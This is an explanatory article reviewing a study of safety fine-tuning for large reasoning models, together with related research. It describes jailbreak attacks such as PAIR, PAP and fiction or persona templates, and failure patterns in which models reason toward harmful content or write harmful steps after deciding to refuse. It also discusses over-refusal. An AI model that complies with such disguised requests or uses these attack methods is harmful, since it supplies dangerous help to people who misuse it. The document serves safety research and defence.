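# Tsinghua CoAI's study of safety fine-tuning for large reasoning models

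## What the study compared and how it measured safety

Large reasoning models are language models trained to write out a long line of reasoning before they answer. Many are very good at mathematics and programming but rather bad at refusing harmful requests. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2026) studied which safety examples a developer should train a model on, given room for about 1,000. They built six candidate training sets, trained four models on each and compared the results. Before any safety training, one of the four models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, solved 93% of the problems in a standard mathematics test and gave unsafe responses to 60% of a set of plainly worded harmful questions.

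Eight of the eleven authors belong to the Conversational AI (CoAI) group at Tsinghua University and three to Huawei Noah's Ark Lab. They posted a first version on 21 May 2025, revised it heavily, and published the final version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in San Diego in July 2026. The versions differ in models and data, so it matters which version a number comes from.

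A reasoning trace is the text a reasoning model writes before its final answer. (The "CoT" in the names of the training sets stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) DeepSeek-R1 shows its trace to the user, while OpenAI's o-series models keep theirs hidden. A visible trace can do harm by itself, because a model may list the steps of a crime in the trace and then refuse the request in its final answer.

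The study covers one training method, supervised fine-tuning, in which a developer trains an existing model further to reproduce example responses. The model learns to imitate the reasoning trace as well as the answer, so it also learns any bad habits in the traces. When another model, usually a stronger one, writes the examples, the method is called distillation and the other model is called the teacher. DeepSeek had already made its "R1-Distill" models this way, by training smaller Qwen and Llama models on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Zhang and colleagues then used distillation again to train safety behaviour into those same models.

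A model can fail by answering harmful requests or by refusing harmless ones, and reducing one failure tends to increase the other. A jailbreak prompt places a harmful request inside text meant to get it past a model's refusals, such as a film scene or an order to play a character without rules. Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program, usually because it resembles a harmful one. A model that refused everything would be safe against jailbreaks but useless, so a safety score means little without an over-refusal score.

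### Why the question arose in early 2025

DeepSeek released R1 with open weights in January 2025. Within weeks, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) published a safety assessment of it, *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. On AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies, R1 responded safely 51.6% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini 70.1%. The gap was wider on a test of willingness to help with cyberattacks, where R1 responded safely 7.4% of the time and o3-mini 80.9%.

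A second comparison bears more directly on training. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter distilled model from Llama 3.3, which had already had safety training. Zhou and colleagues found the distilled model less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four of their benchmarks of harmful prompts. It scored 46.0% against Llama 3.3's 52.9% on AIR-Bench, and 43.2% against 70.4% on a test involving malicious code. They suspected that fine-tuning on reasoning had undone some of the earlier safety training. They also found that R1 usually refused when it considered safety in its trace and judged the request unsafe, and otherwise usually answered. R1's traces were less safe than its final answers. On the malicious-code test, 38.9% of the traces were safe, compared with 49.6% of the answers.

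The assessment supports the conclusion that the open reasoning models of the time were well behind the best closed one on safety, and that distilling reasoning into a model made it less safe. It does not establish that reasoning makes models unsafe. R1 did better on AIR-Bench than DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart (51.6% against 38.8%), and jailbreaks succeeded somewhat less often against both R1 models (about 74%) than against the ordinary models they were paired with (82% to 85%). The open reasoning models were not especially prone to over-refusal either. R1 refused, fully or partly, only 4% of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so there was some room to make it more cautious. *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2026), from the same ACL meeting, reports that reasoning models still tend to be more fragile than ordinary ones when they face risks that arise from reasoning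 itself.

Several groups responded by making safety training sets for reasoning models. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *SafeChain*, which they describe as the first such set with long reasoning traces, and others followed within two months. Each group used its own prompts, teacher model and tests, which made it hard to tell which choices mattered. Zhang and colleagues kept most of these fixed and varied how the training examples were written.

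### Building the training sets

The pipeline starts with 200 harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark. Zhang and colleagues combine each question with 20 hand-written jailbreak templates that members of the group had collected for earlier work, which gives 4,000 prompts. A teacher model responds to the prompts, a safety classifier removes the responses it flags as unsafe, and the researchers randomly pick 1,000 of the rest. Each question therefore appears about five times on average, under different templates. Finally, they add some harmless questions with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model from learning to refuse every prompt.

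The six sets differ in who writes the response and under what instruction:

- Default CoT takes safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 with no special instruction. It is the obvious thing to try, and it turned out to help surprisingly little.
- RealSafe CoT also comes from DeepSeek-R1, under an instruction borrowed from an earlier project, RealSafe-R1: look out for risks while thinking, and refuse if they are very apparent.
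- Improved CoT comes from DeepSeek-R1 under a stricter instruction by Zhang and colleagues. The teacher must refuse a harmful request at once, in both trace and answer, and may not look for another way to fulfil it, even if the request is framed as fiction.
- Short CoT comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without special reasoning training, which had orders to think briefly about safety before answering.
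- Template CoT comes from GPT-4o as well. Its trace checks the request against eight fixed harm categories, among them harassment, violence, misinformation and privacy.
- No CoT has no teacher. Every harmful prompt gets an empty trace and the same one-sentence refusal.

The first three sets make a fairly clean comparison because only the instruction changes. Short CoT differs from Improved CoT in both teacher and length, which makes it harder to attribute any difference in results to length alone.

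The classifier decides what counts as a safe example. In the first version it was LlamaGuard3, one of Meta's models for flagging unsafe text. There was decent evidence for the LlamaGuard family at the time. Jiang and colleagues had labelled responses from six reasoning models by hand and compared four automatic judges against those labels. LlamaGuard agreed with the human label on 88.2% of 272 responses, and the next best judge agreed on 80.9%. LlamaGuard was still wrong on about one response in eight, even though they had already removed 88 responses that were too ambiguous to label.

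Later evidence was much less favourable. In *ReasoningShield*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had three experts label traces from commercial reasoning models and checked how well existing classifiers found the harmful ones. They scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if a classifier catches most of the harmful texts and raises few false alarms. LlamaGuard-3 scored between 13% and 44%, depending on which model had written the traces. It tended to miss harm in the middle of a trace that ended safely. They also trained their own classifier, ReasoningShield, on 7,000 labelled traces, and it scored 91.8% on the benchmark they built alongside it. ReasoningShield came out in the same month as the first version of the Tsinghua study, and the final version of the study uses it as the filter.

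These two results for LlamaGuard are hard to reconcile. Long traces probably explain part of the difference but cannot explain all of it, because LlamaGuard-3 also scored only 30% to 57% on the final answers in the test by Li and colleagues. Different prompts and a stricter standard for what counts as harmful may account for the rest.

### The tests and their precision

To measure safety, Zhang and colleagues used 50 harmful questions from AdvBench, another public benchmark, selected to exclude near-duplicates. Each model receives the questions in their plain wording and through two attacks. PAP automatically rephrases the request to make it persuasive. In PAIR, an attacking model writes a jailbreak prompt and revises it based on the target's reply; the first version allowed up to three attempts. Neither attack uses the 20 templates from training, so the test shows whether a model can recognise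 harmful requests disguised in ways it was not trained on.

The study measures safety by attack success rate, the share of the harmful requests that get an unsafe response, so lower is better. LlamaGuard3 judges the responses in both the first and final versions. In the first version, it also filtered the training examples, so any type of harmful response it missed could enter the training set, be reproduced by the trained model and be counted as safe again. The final version avoids this by using ReasoningShield as the filter, but the attack success rates still depend on how well LlamaGuard3 detects harmful responses.

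With only 50 questions, each one is worth 2 percentage points, and the standard error of a measured rate *p* over *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 13%, the error is √(0.13 × 0.87/50), or about 5 points, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 22%. At 50%, the error is about 7 points. A fall from 60% to 10% is therefore safe to believe, but a 4-point difference between two training sets is only two questions and could well be luck. Averaging the three forms of attack reduces the error less than it might seem to, since all three use the same 50 questions. These estimates also exclude the variation from training the same model twice.

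The study measured over-refusal with XSTest, which includes 250 harmless questions that look dangerous for reasons such as a double meaning or a figure of speech. The paper's final version uses 150 of them, so each question is worth about 0.7 percentage points, and an over-refusal rate of 7% has a standard error of about 2 points.

The first version limited XSTest responses to 256 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes), which could have distorted this measure. The Improved CoT training examples averaged 397 tokens and the Short CoT ones 155. A model that had learned the longer style might be cut off before refusing, which would make its over-refusal rate look lower than it was. It is unclear how often this happened, but it would favour the sets with long traces.

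The remaining tests check whether safety training damages reasoning:

- MATH-500 has 500 school and competition mathematics problems. At 90% correct the standard error is a little over 1 point.
- AIME 2024 has 30 much harder competition problems, which each model attempts four times. If the 120 attempts were independent, a score of 50% would have an error of about 4.6 points. As a guide to how the model would do on other problems the score is shakier than that, because there are still only 30 of them.
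- LiveCodeBench contributes 166 programming problems from October 2024 to January 2025. Scores near 60% have an error of about 4 points.

The average of the three has a standard error of roughly 2 points, so small increases or decreases are weak evidence of a real change.

### What changed between the two versions

| | First version (May 2025) | Final version (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter for safe responses | LlamaGuard3 | ReasoningShield |
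| Safety examples | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmless examples mixed in | 4,000 mathematics problems | 100 XSTest questions |
| Models | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, s1.1-3B and 14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and 32B, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B |

The harmless data changed more between the first and final versions than the example counts suggest. In the first version, safety examples made up a fifth of the training set but far less of its text, because DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the mathematics problems averaged about 2,300 tokens. With Improved CoT, only about 4% of the training text concerned safety. In the final version, ten of every eleven examples concern safety.

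It also changes what the over-refusal test measures. The 100 harmless training questions now come from XSTest, and the test uses the other 150. No question appears in both sets, but both play on the same kinds of misunderstanding, so lower over-refusal in the final version may partly reflect training on similar questions. The first version did not train on XSTest questions, and it seems to have tested on all 250, since its over-refusal rates come in steps of 0.4 points.

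The study replaced two models, s1.1-3B and s1.1-14B, which had learned to reason from only 1,000 curated examples, compared with 800,000 for the R1-Distill series. Reasoning learned from so few examples might be easier to damage. The replacements include Qwen3-14B, which already had some safety training that worked on undisguised requests. It gave unsafe responses to 4% of the plain harmful questions, but to 92% of them under PAIR.

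Only R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B appear in both versions. The filter and the harmless data both changed between versions, so there is no way to tell which change caused a difference in these models' scores.

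## Writing the safe examples

Default CoT, the set of safe responses that DeepSeek-R1 wrote without special instruction, did little to protect models against disguised requests. When Zhang and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on it, the success rate of the PAIR attack fell only from 66% to 54%, a difference of six questions out of 50. Chance alone can produce a gap that large, since PAIR's success rate against R1-Distill-Qwen-32B before any safety training was 76% in the paper's first version and 64% in the final one.

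The first and final versions of the paper report the same fall for the 7B model, although the final version used a much better safety filter. Better filtering was apparently not enough to change the result, but the harmless training data also differed between the versions.

In the first version, the model's rate of unsafe responses to plainly worded harmful requests fell from 60% to 10%, but under PAP, the persuasive rephrasing attack, it fell only from 64% to 50%. This is odd, because every harmful request in the training set used a jailbreak template.

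Jiang and colleagues had run into the same problem in February 2025 with forty times as many examples. To build SafeChain, they sampled five responses from DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter distilled model for each of 50,000 prompts, and kept a prompt only if LlamaGuard judged all five safe. Training R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on the resulting 40,000 examples raised its share of safe responses from 36.4% to 53.4% on StrongReject, a set of openly harmful requests, and from 49.6% to 61.2% on jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

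When Jiang and colleagues trained the same model on GPT-3.5's responses to the same prompts, it responded safely 95.2% and 96.8% of the time, so the prompts were not the problem. But those responses had no reasoning traces, and the model's score on the LiveCodeBench programming test fell from 39.3% to 14.5%, whereas training on SafeChain left it unchanged. A developer would therefore want to keep R1's style of reasoning but remove whatever makes its safe responses such poor training data.

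### Five risky patterns

For the first version, Zhang and colleagues read 100 unsafe responses that PAIR had drawn from models trained on Default CoT. They found three kinds of failure. The most common was a lack of safety awareness, and the other two were overthinking and reasoning that contradicted the answer. They also found similar passages in the training examples, all of which had passed the safety filter. The final version splits overthinking into three patterns, for a total of five.

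Suppose a user asks the model to play a retired bomb-maker who tells a detective exactly how he built his devices. The patterns would look like this:

- **Lack of safety awareness:** the model plans the scene, its pacing and its technical detail, and never considers that the instructions might work outside the story.
- **Strong vacillation:** the model notices the danger but keeps wondering whether to give the real steps anyway, since this is only fiction.
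- **Weak vacillation:** the model firmly decides not to give any steps, but considers staying in character, perhaps by having the bomb-maker gruffly decline to talk.
- **Harmful additions:** the model mentions a useful component or method while it reasons, even if it means to refuse. One sentence is enough.
- **Reasoning that contradicts the answer:** the model concludes that it must refuse, then writes the steps. An unexplained refusal after reasoning that found the request acceptable also counts.

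Weak vacillation can look so innocent that most people would not call it a fault. In one training example from the first version, the user asked for an article that minimised the Armenian genocide, formatted as a list of four-word strings. R1 decided to refuse and then worked out how to put its refusal into that format. Nothing in a response like that would lead a safety classifier to remove it.

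For the final version, Zhang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 label the patterns. o3 received the request and the full response, wrote an analysis and marked each pattern as present or absent. It judged the first four from the trace alone and the last by comparing the trace with the answer. The researchers instructed it not to let satire, personas or disclaimers excuse harmful content. They also told it that weak vacillation is risky because engaging with a harmful framing lends it legitimacy, which is a hypothesis that o3's labels cannot confirm.

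### Removing the patterns

The safety filter made weak vacillation more common, raising its share of R1's responses from 33% to 66%. This is probably because the filter removes the responses in which R1 complied, and many of the remaining refusals play along with the user's scenario.

Zhang and colleagues then tested which patterns mattered by training on sets of 250 examples. Removing every pattern except weak vacillation did not make the trained model safer. Removing weak vacillation as well cut attack success from 45% to 21%. They do not say which attack these rates refer to. A single run on 50 questions can only give even percentages, so 45% and 21% are presumably averages over several runs.

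A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But only 6.6% of the data remains after all five patterns are removed, and the remaining examples are probably not typical. They may come from requests so blatant that R1 refused them at once, or from templates without a persona, and they may also be shorter. Any of these differences could account for part of the improvement. The experiment also doesn't show whether removing weak vacillation alone would have been enough.

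R1 can play along with a scenario and still stop before the dangerous part. A smaller model that imitates R1 may learn to play along more easily than it learns to stop, which would plausibly explain why such a harmless habit does damage. In one failure that Zhang and colleagues show, the prompt cast a model trained on Default CoT as a secret agent designing a weapon. The model's reasoning included a reminder to avoid real-world vulnerabilities, but it then began structuring a cyberweapon step by step.

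If 6.6% of examples pass the filter, a developer would need about 15,000 prompts to get 1,000 clean examples. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped trying to filter out the bad patterns and instead prompted the teacher model to avoid them.

### Two instructions for the teacher

The RealSafe and Improved instructions both ask R1 to look for risks while it reasons, but they differ on most other points:

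| | RealSafe | Improved |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Try your best to answer | Assess the risks first |
| When to refuse | The risks are very apparent | The request violates rules or policies |
| Harmful details in the trace | No explicit rule | None anywhere in the response |
| Fiction and workarounds | No explicit rule | Refuse at once, even if the request is fictional, without looking for another way to fulfil it |
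| Attempts to reframe a harmful request | No explicit rule | Do not go along with them |
| Matching trace and answer | No explicit rule | Refuse in both, and open the answer with "Sorry" |

The rule about fiction and workarounds is the one that addresses both weak and strong vacillation. Under the Improved instruction, R1 should answer the request as usual if it finds no clear risk.

The final version reports these success rates for PAIR, in percent:

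| Training set | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 82 | 92 | 64 | 76 |
| Default CoT | 54 | 58 | 90 | 50 | 63 |
| RealSafe CoT | 32 | 26 | 32 | 14 | 26 |
| Improved CoT | 12 | 14 | 18 | 8 | 13 |

The two versions give different headline numbers for this result. The first version reports a fall from 77% to 7%, and the final version reports a fall from 63% to 13%. Much of the difference comes from the starting point, which is the average for untrained models in the first version and the average after training on Default CoT in the final one. Measured from untrained models, the fall in the final version is from 76% to 13%. Measured from Default CoT, the fall in the first version is from 50% to 7%. The Improved instruction works well in both versions, but attacks still succeeded about twice as often in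 the final one.

Improved CoT beat RealSafe CoT on every model in both versions, by 6 to 20 points, so the stricter wording very probably helps. But most of the gain comes from moving from Default CoT to RealSafe CoT. In the final version, that change lowered attack success by 37 points, and moving on to Improved CoT lowered it by another 13. In the first version, the drops were 32 and 11 points. RealSafe has no rule against playing along with a harmful framing, so simply asking the teacher to watch for risks accounts for most of the gain, though that request may also make R1 less inclined to play along.

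The Improved instruction also did not fully remove the habits it targeted. In one of its training examples, R1 refuses to explain how to make a poison but plans to open with the villain's laugh that the user had asked for, which is weak vacillation by the study's definition. Contradictions remained in the trained models too. When asked for a plan to steal an artifact, one model decided in its reasoning to refuse outright and began its answer with an apology, but then wrote a step-by-step guide.

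The trained models also learned the wording of the instruction. In one successful refusal, a trained model wrote that its answer should start with "Sorry" as its instructions required, although only R1 had received those instructions.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the teacher to check whether the effect was specific to R1. Average attack success was 30.0% with Default CoT and 14.7% with Improved CoT. The instruction therefore also works with another teacher, although it only halved attack success there.

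### Partial help instead of flat refusal

OpenAI took almost the opposite approach with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent when it should judge its own output. Their example is a technical question about igniting a fireworks compound. OpenAI's o3 answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when it read slightly more like a plan, though both wordings asked for the same information.

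Safe-completion training starts with supervised fine-tuning, which teaches the model to answer harmless requests in full, give general guidance on restricted topics without working details, and refuse other requests with a reason and some alternatives. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, where it writes its own responses and learns from the rewards they receive. Each reward is *r* = *h* × *s*, where *h* is the response's helpfulness and *s* its safety, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe response gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it is unhelpful.

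OpenAI used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users to compare two models that differed only in their safety training, one with safe-completion training and one with refusal training. The safe-completion model was safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses, and about equally safe on malicious ones. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% of the other model's. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other model more helpful in 30%.

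GPT-5 also beat o3 on safety, by 9 points on the ambiguous requests and 10 on the malicious ones, though the two models differ in many other ways. Its unsafe responses were less harmful too. On prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of them were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Under this scheme, a response that plays a bomb-maker without revealing anything dangerous could earn a good reward, while the Improved instruction forbids it. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because OpenAI also wants a refusal when the user clearly intends harm, and the Tsinghua training questions are harmful by design. The training methods also differ. Reinforcement learning penalises a model whenever its partial help goes too far, while supervised fine-tuning only shows it cases where the teacher stopped in time. Yuan and colleagues also tested on ordinary user prompts,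 which are much less adversarial than an attack like PAIR. Weak vacillation is therefore probably bad for a small model to copy rather than bad in itself.

### Learning to recover from bad reasoning

The Improved instruction is also meant to produce clean traces, in which the teacher spots the risk and refuses without wavering. A model trained only on these gets little practice at correcting reasoning that has gone wrong. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. When R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was made to continue from 200 words of reasoning by a much less safe model, its share of safe responses on StrongReject fell from 72% to 35%.

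Their method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning to train models to recover from flawed reasoning. For some training prompts, the researchers supply a flawed opening to the reasoning trace, typically 500 words long. The opening is unsafe if the request is harmful and overcautious if the request is harmless. The model continues from there and is rewarded only for its final answer, so it has to correct the flawed reasoning to do well. Training adjusts the model only on the text it wrote itself, so it does not learn to imitate the flawed opening.

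Peng and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B on 5,000 prompts, of which 1,000 were harmful, 1,000 were harmless but easy to refuse by mistake, and 3,000 were mathematics problems. These are the percentages of safe responses, so higher is better:

| Training | StrongReject | StrongReject with a flawed opening | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 24.4 |
| SafeChain | 68.1 | 60.4 | 46.6 |
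| Supervised fine-tuning, same data as RECAP | 73.5 | 57.5 | 71.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, same data | 96.8 | 79.2 | 72.9 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 88.8 |

Reinforcement learning alone accounts for nearly all the gain on openly harmful requests. The flawed openings help mainly against jailbreaks, where they add 16 points even though nobody tampers with the trace during that test. They did not make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. It gave helpful responses to 91.9% of the XSTest questions, up from 90.4% before training.

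Peng and colleagues also tried openings taken from safe reasoning, which worked worse than using no openings. The researchers suggest that the model could earn its reward by following the safe opening, and so never learned to correct an unsafe one. Using flawed openings on every harmful prompt worked less well than using them on half, because the model got no practice at starting its own reasoning safely.

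This is consistent with the removal experiment, because supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the whole trace, flaws included, while RECAP rewards it for recovering from flaws that came from elsewhere. But it does suggest that clean examples do not fully prepare a model to recover from a flawed trace. The Tsinghua tests would not reveal this weakness, since neither PAIR nor PAP interferes with the trace.

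### Letting the model write its own examples

An outside teacher may not be necessary. In *THINKSAFE*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had each model write its own training examples. They put a short instruction before every harmful prompt, such as "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." They then filtered the responses with LlamaGuard3 and trained the model on what was left, together with its ordinary responses to harmless prompts.

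The argument for this is that a model's own responses should disturb its other abilities least. Let *p* be the distribution of the model's responses to a prompt, α the fraction that pass the safety filter, and *p*⁺ the distribution of those that pass. For any distribution *r* made up only of responses that pass,

KL(*r* ‖ *p*) = −log α + KL(*r* ‖ *p*⁺),

where KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the same for every choice of *r*, and the second is zero only when *r* = *p*⁺. The model's own filtered responses are therefore the safe training data closest to what it already does, and a teacher's responses are further away unless the teacher happens to match it. The refusal instruction also shifts the distribution, so this guarantee holds exactly only for the harmless prompts.

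Without the instruction, the method fails much as Default CoT did. Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if all five were safe, as SafeChain does. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of being kept, so the training set fills up with prompts the model already answered safely. Their measure was the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate (lower is better). For Qwen3-8B, this average rose from 19.6% to 21.3% without the instruction and fell to 4.5% with it.

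Qwen3-4B's harmful responses on HarmBench also fell, from 38.2% to 9.6%, and its average reasoning score rose from 74.5% to 77.2%. Lee and colleagues also tried instructions that referred to risk or to intent, but both did worse than telling the model that the prompt was harmful. This fits the Tsinghua result that a firmer instruction produces better examples.

The gains were much smaller on the R1-Distill models, the most relevant to the Tsinghua study. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B still gave harmful responses to 40.2% of the HarmBench prompts, down from 57.0%. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the method's combined safety average was 19.1%, worse than the 13.6% for STAR-1, a set of 1,000 examples from a larger teacher, though the method preserved reasoning better. Self-written examples depend on the model already being able to write a good refusal, so a model that has lost most of its safety training may still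 need a teacher.

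## Choosing how much reasoning the examples contain

An example refusal can include a long chain of reasoning, a few sentences, or none. Zhang and colleagues suspected that long traces could do harm, because R1 sometimes recognised a danger but arrived at unsafe ideas as it kept reasoning. They built Short CoT, Template CoT and No CoT to test how little reasoning the examples needed.

For Short CoT, GPT-4o had to keep its reasoning "short and precise" and never refuse without reasoning first. For Template CoT, it received the list of eight harm categories and one worked example, in which a harmless question about online privacy gets eight "No"s and then a helpful answer.

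Given a request about pirating software, a model trained on Template CoT first wrote that piracy is illegal and unethical, then went through the list of eight categories. It answered no for harassment, hate and privacy, but yes for "illicit/violent" because the request involved illegal activity. It concluded that the request was harmful and refused. Piracy isn't violent, and none of the categories really covers it, so the model could reach the right verdict only by applying one of them too broadly.

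The examples average 17 tokens, counting the final answer, in No CoT, 155 in Short CoT, 176 in Template CoT, 397 in Improved CoT, 435 in RealSafe CoT and 566 in Default CoT.

Much shorter traces gave about the same protection. These are attack success rates in percent, averaged over the four models in each version and the three forms of attack:

| Training set | Teacher | Average length (tokens) | First version | Final version |
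|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improved CoT | DeepSeek-R1 | 397 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Template CoT | GPT-4o | 176 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Short CoT | GPT-4o | 155 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| No CoT | None | 17 | 17.5 | 31.5 |

With 50 questions, the gaps between the top three sets are too small to rank them. On R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, all three scored 4.7% in the first version.

They differ a little more under the PAIR attack. In the first version, the attack succeeded more often against Short CoT than against Improved CoT on all four models, with average success rates of 12% and 7%. But it succeeded only 7.5% of the time against Template CoT, which has the same teacher as Short CoT and is nearly as short. The gap, if it is real, probably has more to do with the content of the traces than with their length.

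### Why a short trace can be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by comparing responses to a request for instructions to make ricin, a deadly poison. The Short CoT trace identifies the request, notes the danger and refuses. The Template CoT trace answers yes to five of the eight categories, including misinformation, which hardly fits the request. The Improved CoT trace also covers whether the user is just curious, whether a hypothetical framing would matter, and how to word the refusal.

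All three traces analyse the request, check it against a policy and refuse. According to Zhang and colleagues, the extra thoughts in longer traces rarely change the verdict. That is plausible for the questions they used, which are obviously harmful once the disguise is removed. The 2026 survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern in ordinary reasoning tasks, where the best trace length rises with difficulty and falls as the model improves. Borderline requests might need more thought, but the attack tests contain few of them.

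Some of the failures do seem to result from too little thought. One user asked a model trained on Template CoT how a malicious actor would break into a company's network. Under the privacy category, the model noted that the request involved sensitive information about security weaknesses. But the user had described the purpose as educational, so the model accepted the request and gave an overview of the steps. The template's checklist covers kinds of harm but has no rule about excuses like this one. A model trained on Short CoT did worse with a film scene about sabotaging a city's transport, because it started looking for weak points in the subway without first checking whether it should help.

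*RAPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reason about risk, argues that a one-sentence safety judgement is unreliable against complex attack prompts. It treats a reasoning trace as a series of steps, some of which contain a safety judgement. If the prompt is complicated and the trace is long, one or two judgements may not be enough to keep the model from complying. If so, the right amount of safety reasoning depends on the prompt, whereas Short CoT examples are meant to be brief for every prompt.

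In the abstract of the first version, but not of the final one, Zhang and colleagues also claimed that short traces were easier to learn. They trained two of the smaller models at three learning rates, for one, three or five passes through the data. Short CoT and Template CoT worked with low learning rates and few passes, while Improved CoT needed more training or a higher rate. However, the longer traces did not seem to need more examples. With 400 safety examples instead of 1,000, average attack success on R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was 6.0% for Improved CoT, 5.3% for Short CoT and 6.0% for Template CoT.

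### Length and teacher

DeepSeek-R1 wrote the long traces and GPT-4o wrote the short ones, so a difference between the teachers could hide an effect of length. For example, if long traces were worse but R1 were the better teacher, the two effects could cancel out.

Zhang and colleagues also tried other teachers. Replacing GPT-4o with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet doubled average attack success with Short CoT from 7.3% to 14.7%. Replacing R1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the rate with Improved CoT from 6.7% to 14.7%. Long and short traces therefore performed about equally with both pairs of teachers, which gives some support to the main claim, but changing the teacher made far more difference than changing the length.

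These rates look like they come from 150 responses by a single model, in which case the doubling is from 11 unsafe responses to 22, and chance could account for part of it. A better test would have the same teacher write a long and a short trace for every prompt.

Two other papers offer indirect evidence. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) studied ordinary chat models and separated the refusal from the reasons given for it. Cutting the reasons to one sentence made only small and mixed differences, though the main measure was wrongful refusal of harmless requests. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* reports that stronger teachers do not always produce better students, and that a teacher whose reasoning heads towards a conclusion can be more useful than one that explores many branches. These findings come from reasoning tasks, but they are consistent with how poorly R1's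 uninstructed responses worked as safety examples.

### Refusing without any reasoning

After training on No CoT, a model that recognises a request as harmful leaves its reasoning trace empty and refuses. If it doesn't, it may reason as usual and comply. The outcome therefore depends on whether the model can recognise the harm from the prompt alone, before it starts to reason.

In the first version, this worked well on three of the four models. Average attack success fell from 56% to 9% on R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, from 81% to 13% on s1.1-3B, and from 82% to 7% on s1.1-14B. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned to refuse most plainly worded requests, but PAIR still succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 66% before training. The average score on the three reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points on every model.

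The No CoT results are much worse in the final version than in the first. No CoT training left the 7B model about as unsafe as before. Qwen3-14B's score on the LiveCodeBench programming test dropped from 63.9% to 25.9%, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on MATH-500 dropped from 92.2% to 52.2%. In the first version, the same 32B model scored 85.2% on MATH-500 after No CoT training.

The most likely explanation is the change in harmless data. The long mathematics solutions in the first version gave the model many examples of reasoning on harmless requests, whereas nearly all the examples in the final version trained it to write an empty trace. The new safety filter is unlikely to be the cause, because every No CoT response is the same sentence.

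This is not proof, however, because other settings also changed between the versions, and the training set shrank from 5,000 examples to 1,100. Also, Qwen3-14B lost ability only in programming and the 32B model only in mathematics, whereas a general habit of skipping the trace should have hurt both models in both subjects.

Lee and colleagues ran a more controlled test as part of their work on self-written examples, removing the reasoning from the refusals but keeping full traces in the responses to harmless prompts. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this raised the combined safety average (lower is better) from 29.5% to 44.4%, no better than the 43.7% before any safety training. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the safety average rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its average reasoning score fell from 67.6% to 64.1%. The smallest model they tried, Qwen3-0.6B, became slightly safer without the reasoning, although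 its reasoning score fell by 2 points.

Both studies found that bare refusals do little for the 7B model. The modest loss of reasoning ability also fits the idea that full traces on harmless prompts keep that ability from collapsing. But the safety average includes over-refusal, so part of the increase could come from refusing harmless requests. The test compares some reasoning with none, so it doesn't show how much reasoning is enough.

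### Whether reasoning itself weakens safety

Training on long reasoning traces can make a model less safe even when the data has nothing to do with safety. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) trained three base models on mathematics problems with long traces, and separately on the same questions and answers without the traces. Attack success rose substantially on all three models after training with the traces, and much less after training without them. The suggested reason is that long traces teach a model to keep looking for a way around obstacles, so when it gets a harmful request, it reasons its way past its tendency to refuse.

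Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, compared the same R1-Distill models with reasoning switched on and off. The first three columns of results give attack success in percent, so lower is better, and the last two give the percentage of problems solved:

| Model | Reasoning | StrongReject | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
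| Qwen-7B | On | 70.9 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 89.8 | 50.0 |
| Qwen-7B | Off | 3.1 | 24.8 | 11.2 | 77.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama-8B | On | 32.3 | 71.1 | 65.0 | 87.4 | 40.0 |
| Llama-8B | Off | 3.6 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 70.2 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-14B | On | 53.7 | 66.8 | 49.0 | 91.8 | 56.7 |
| Qwen-14B | Off | 0.5 | 14.5 | 4.0 | 76.2 | 21.1 |

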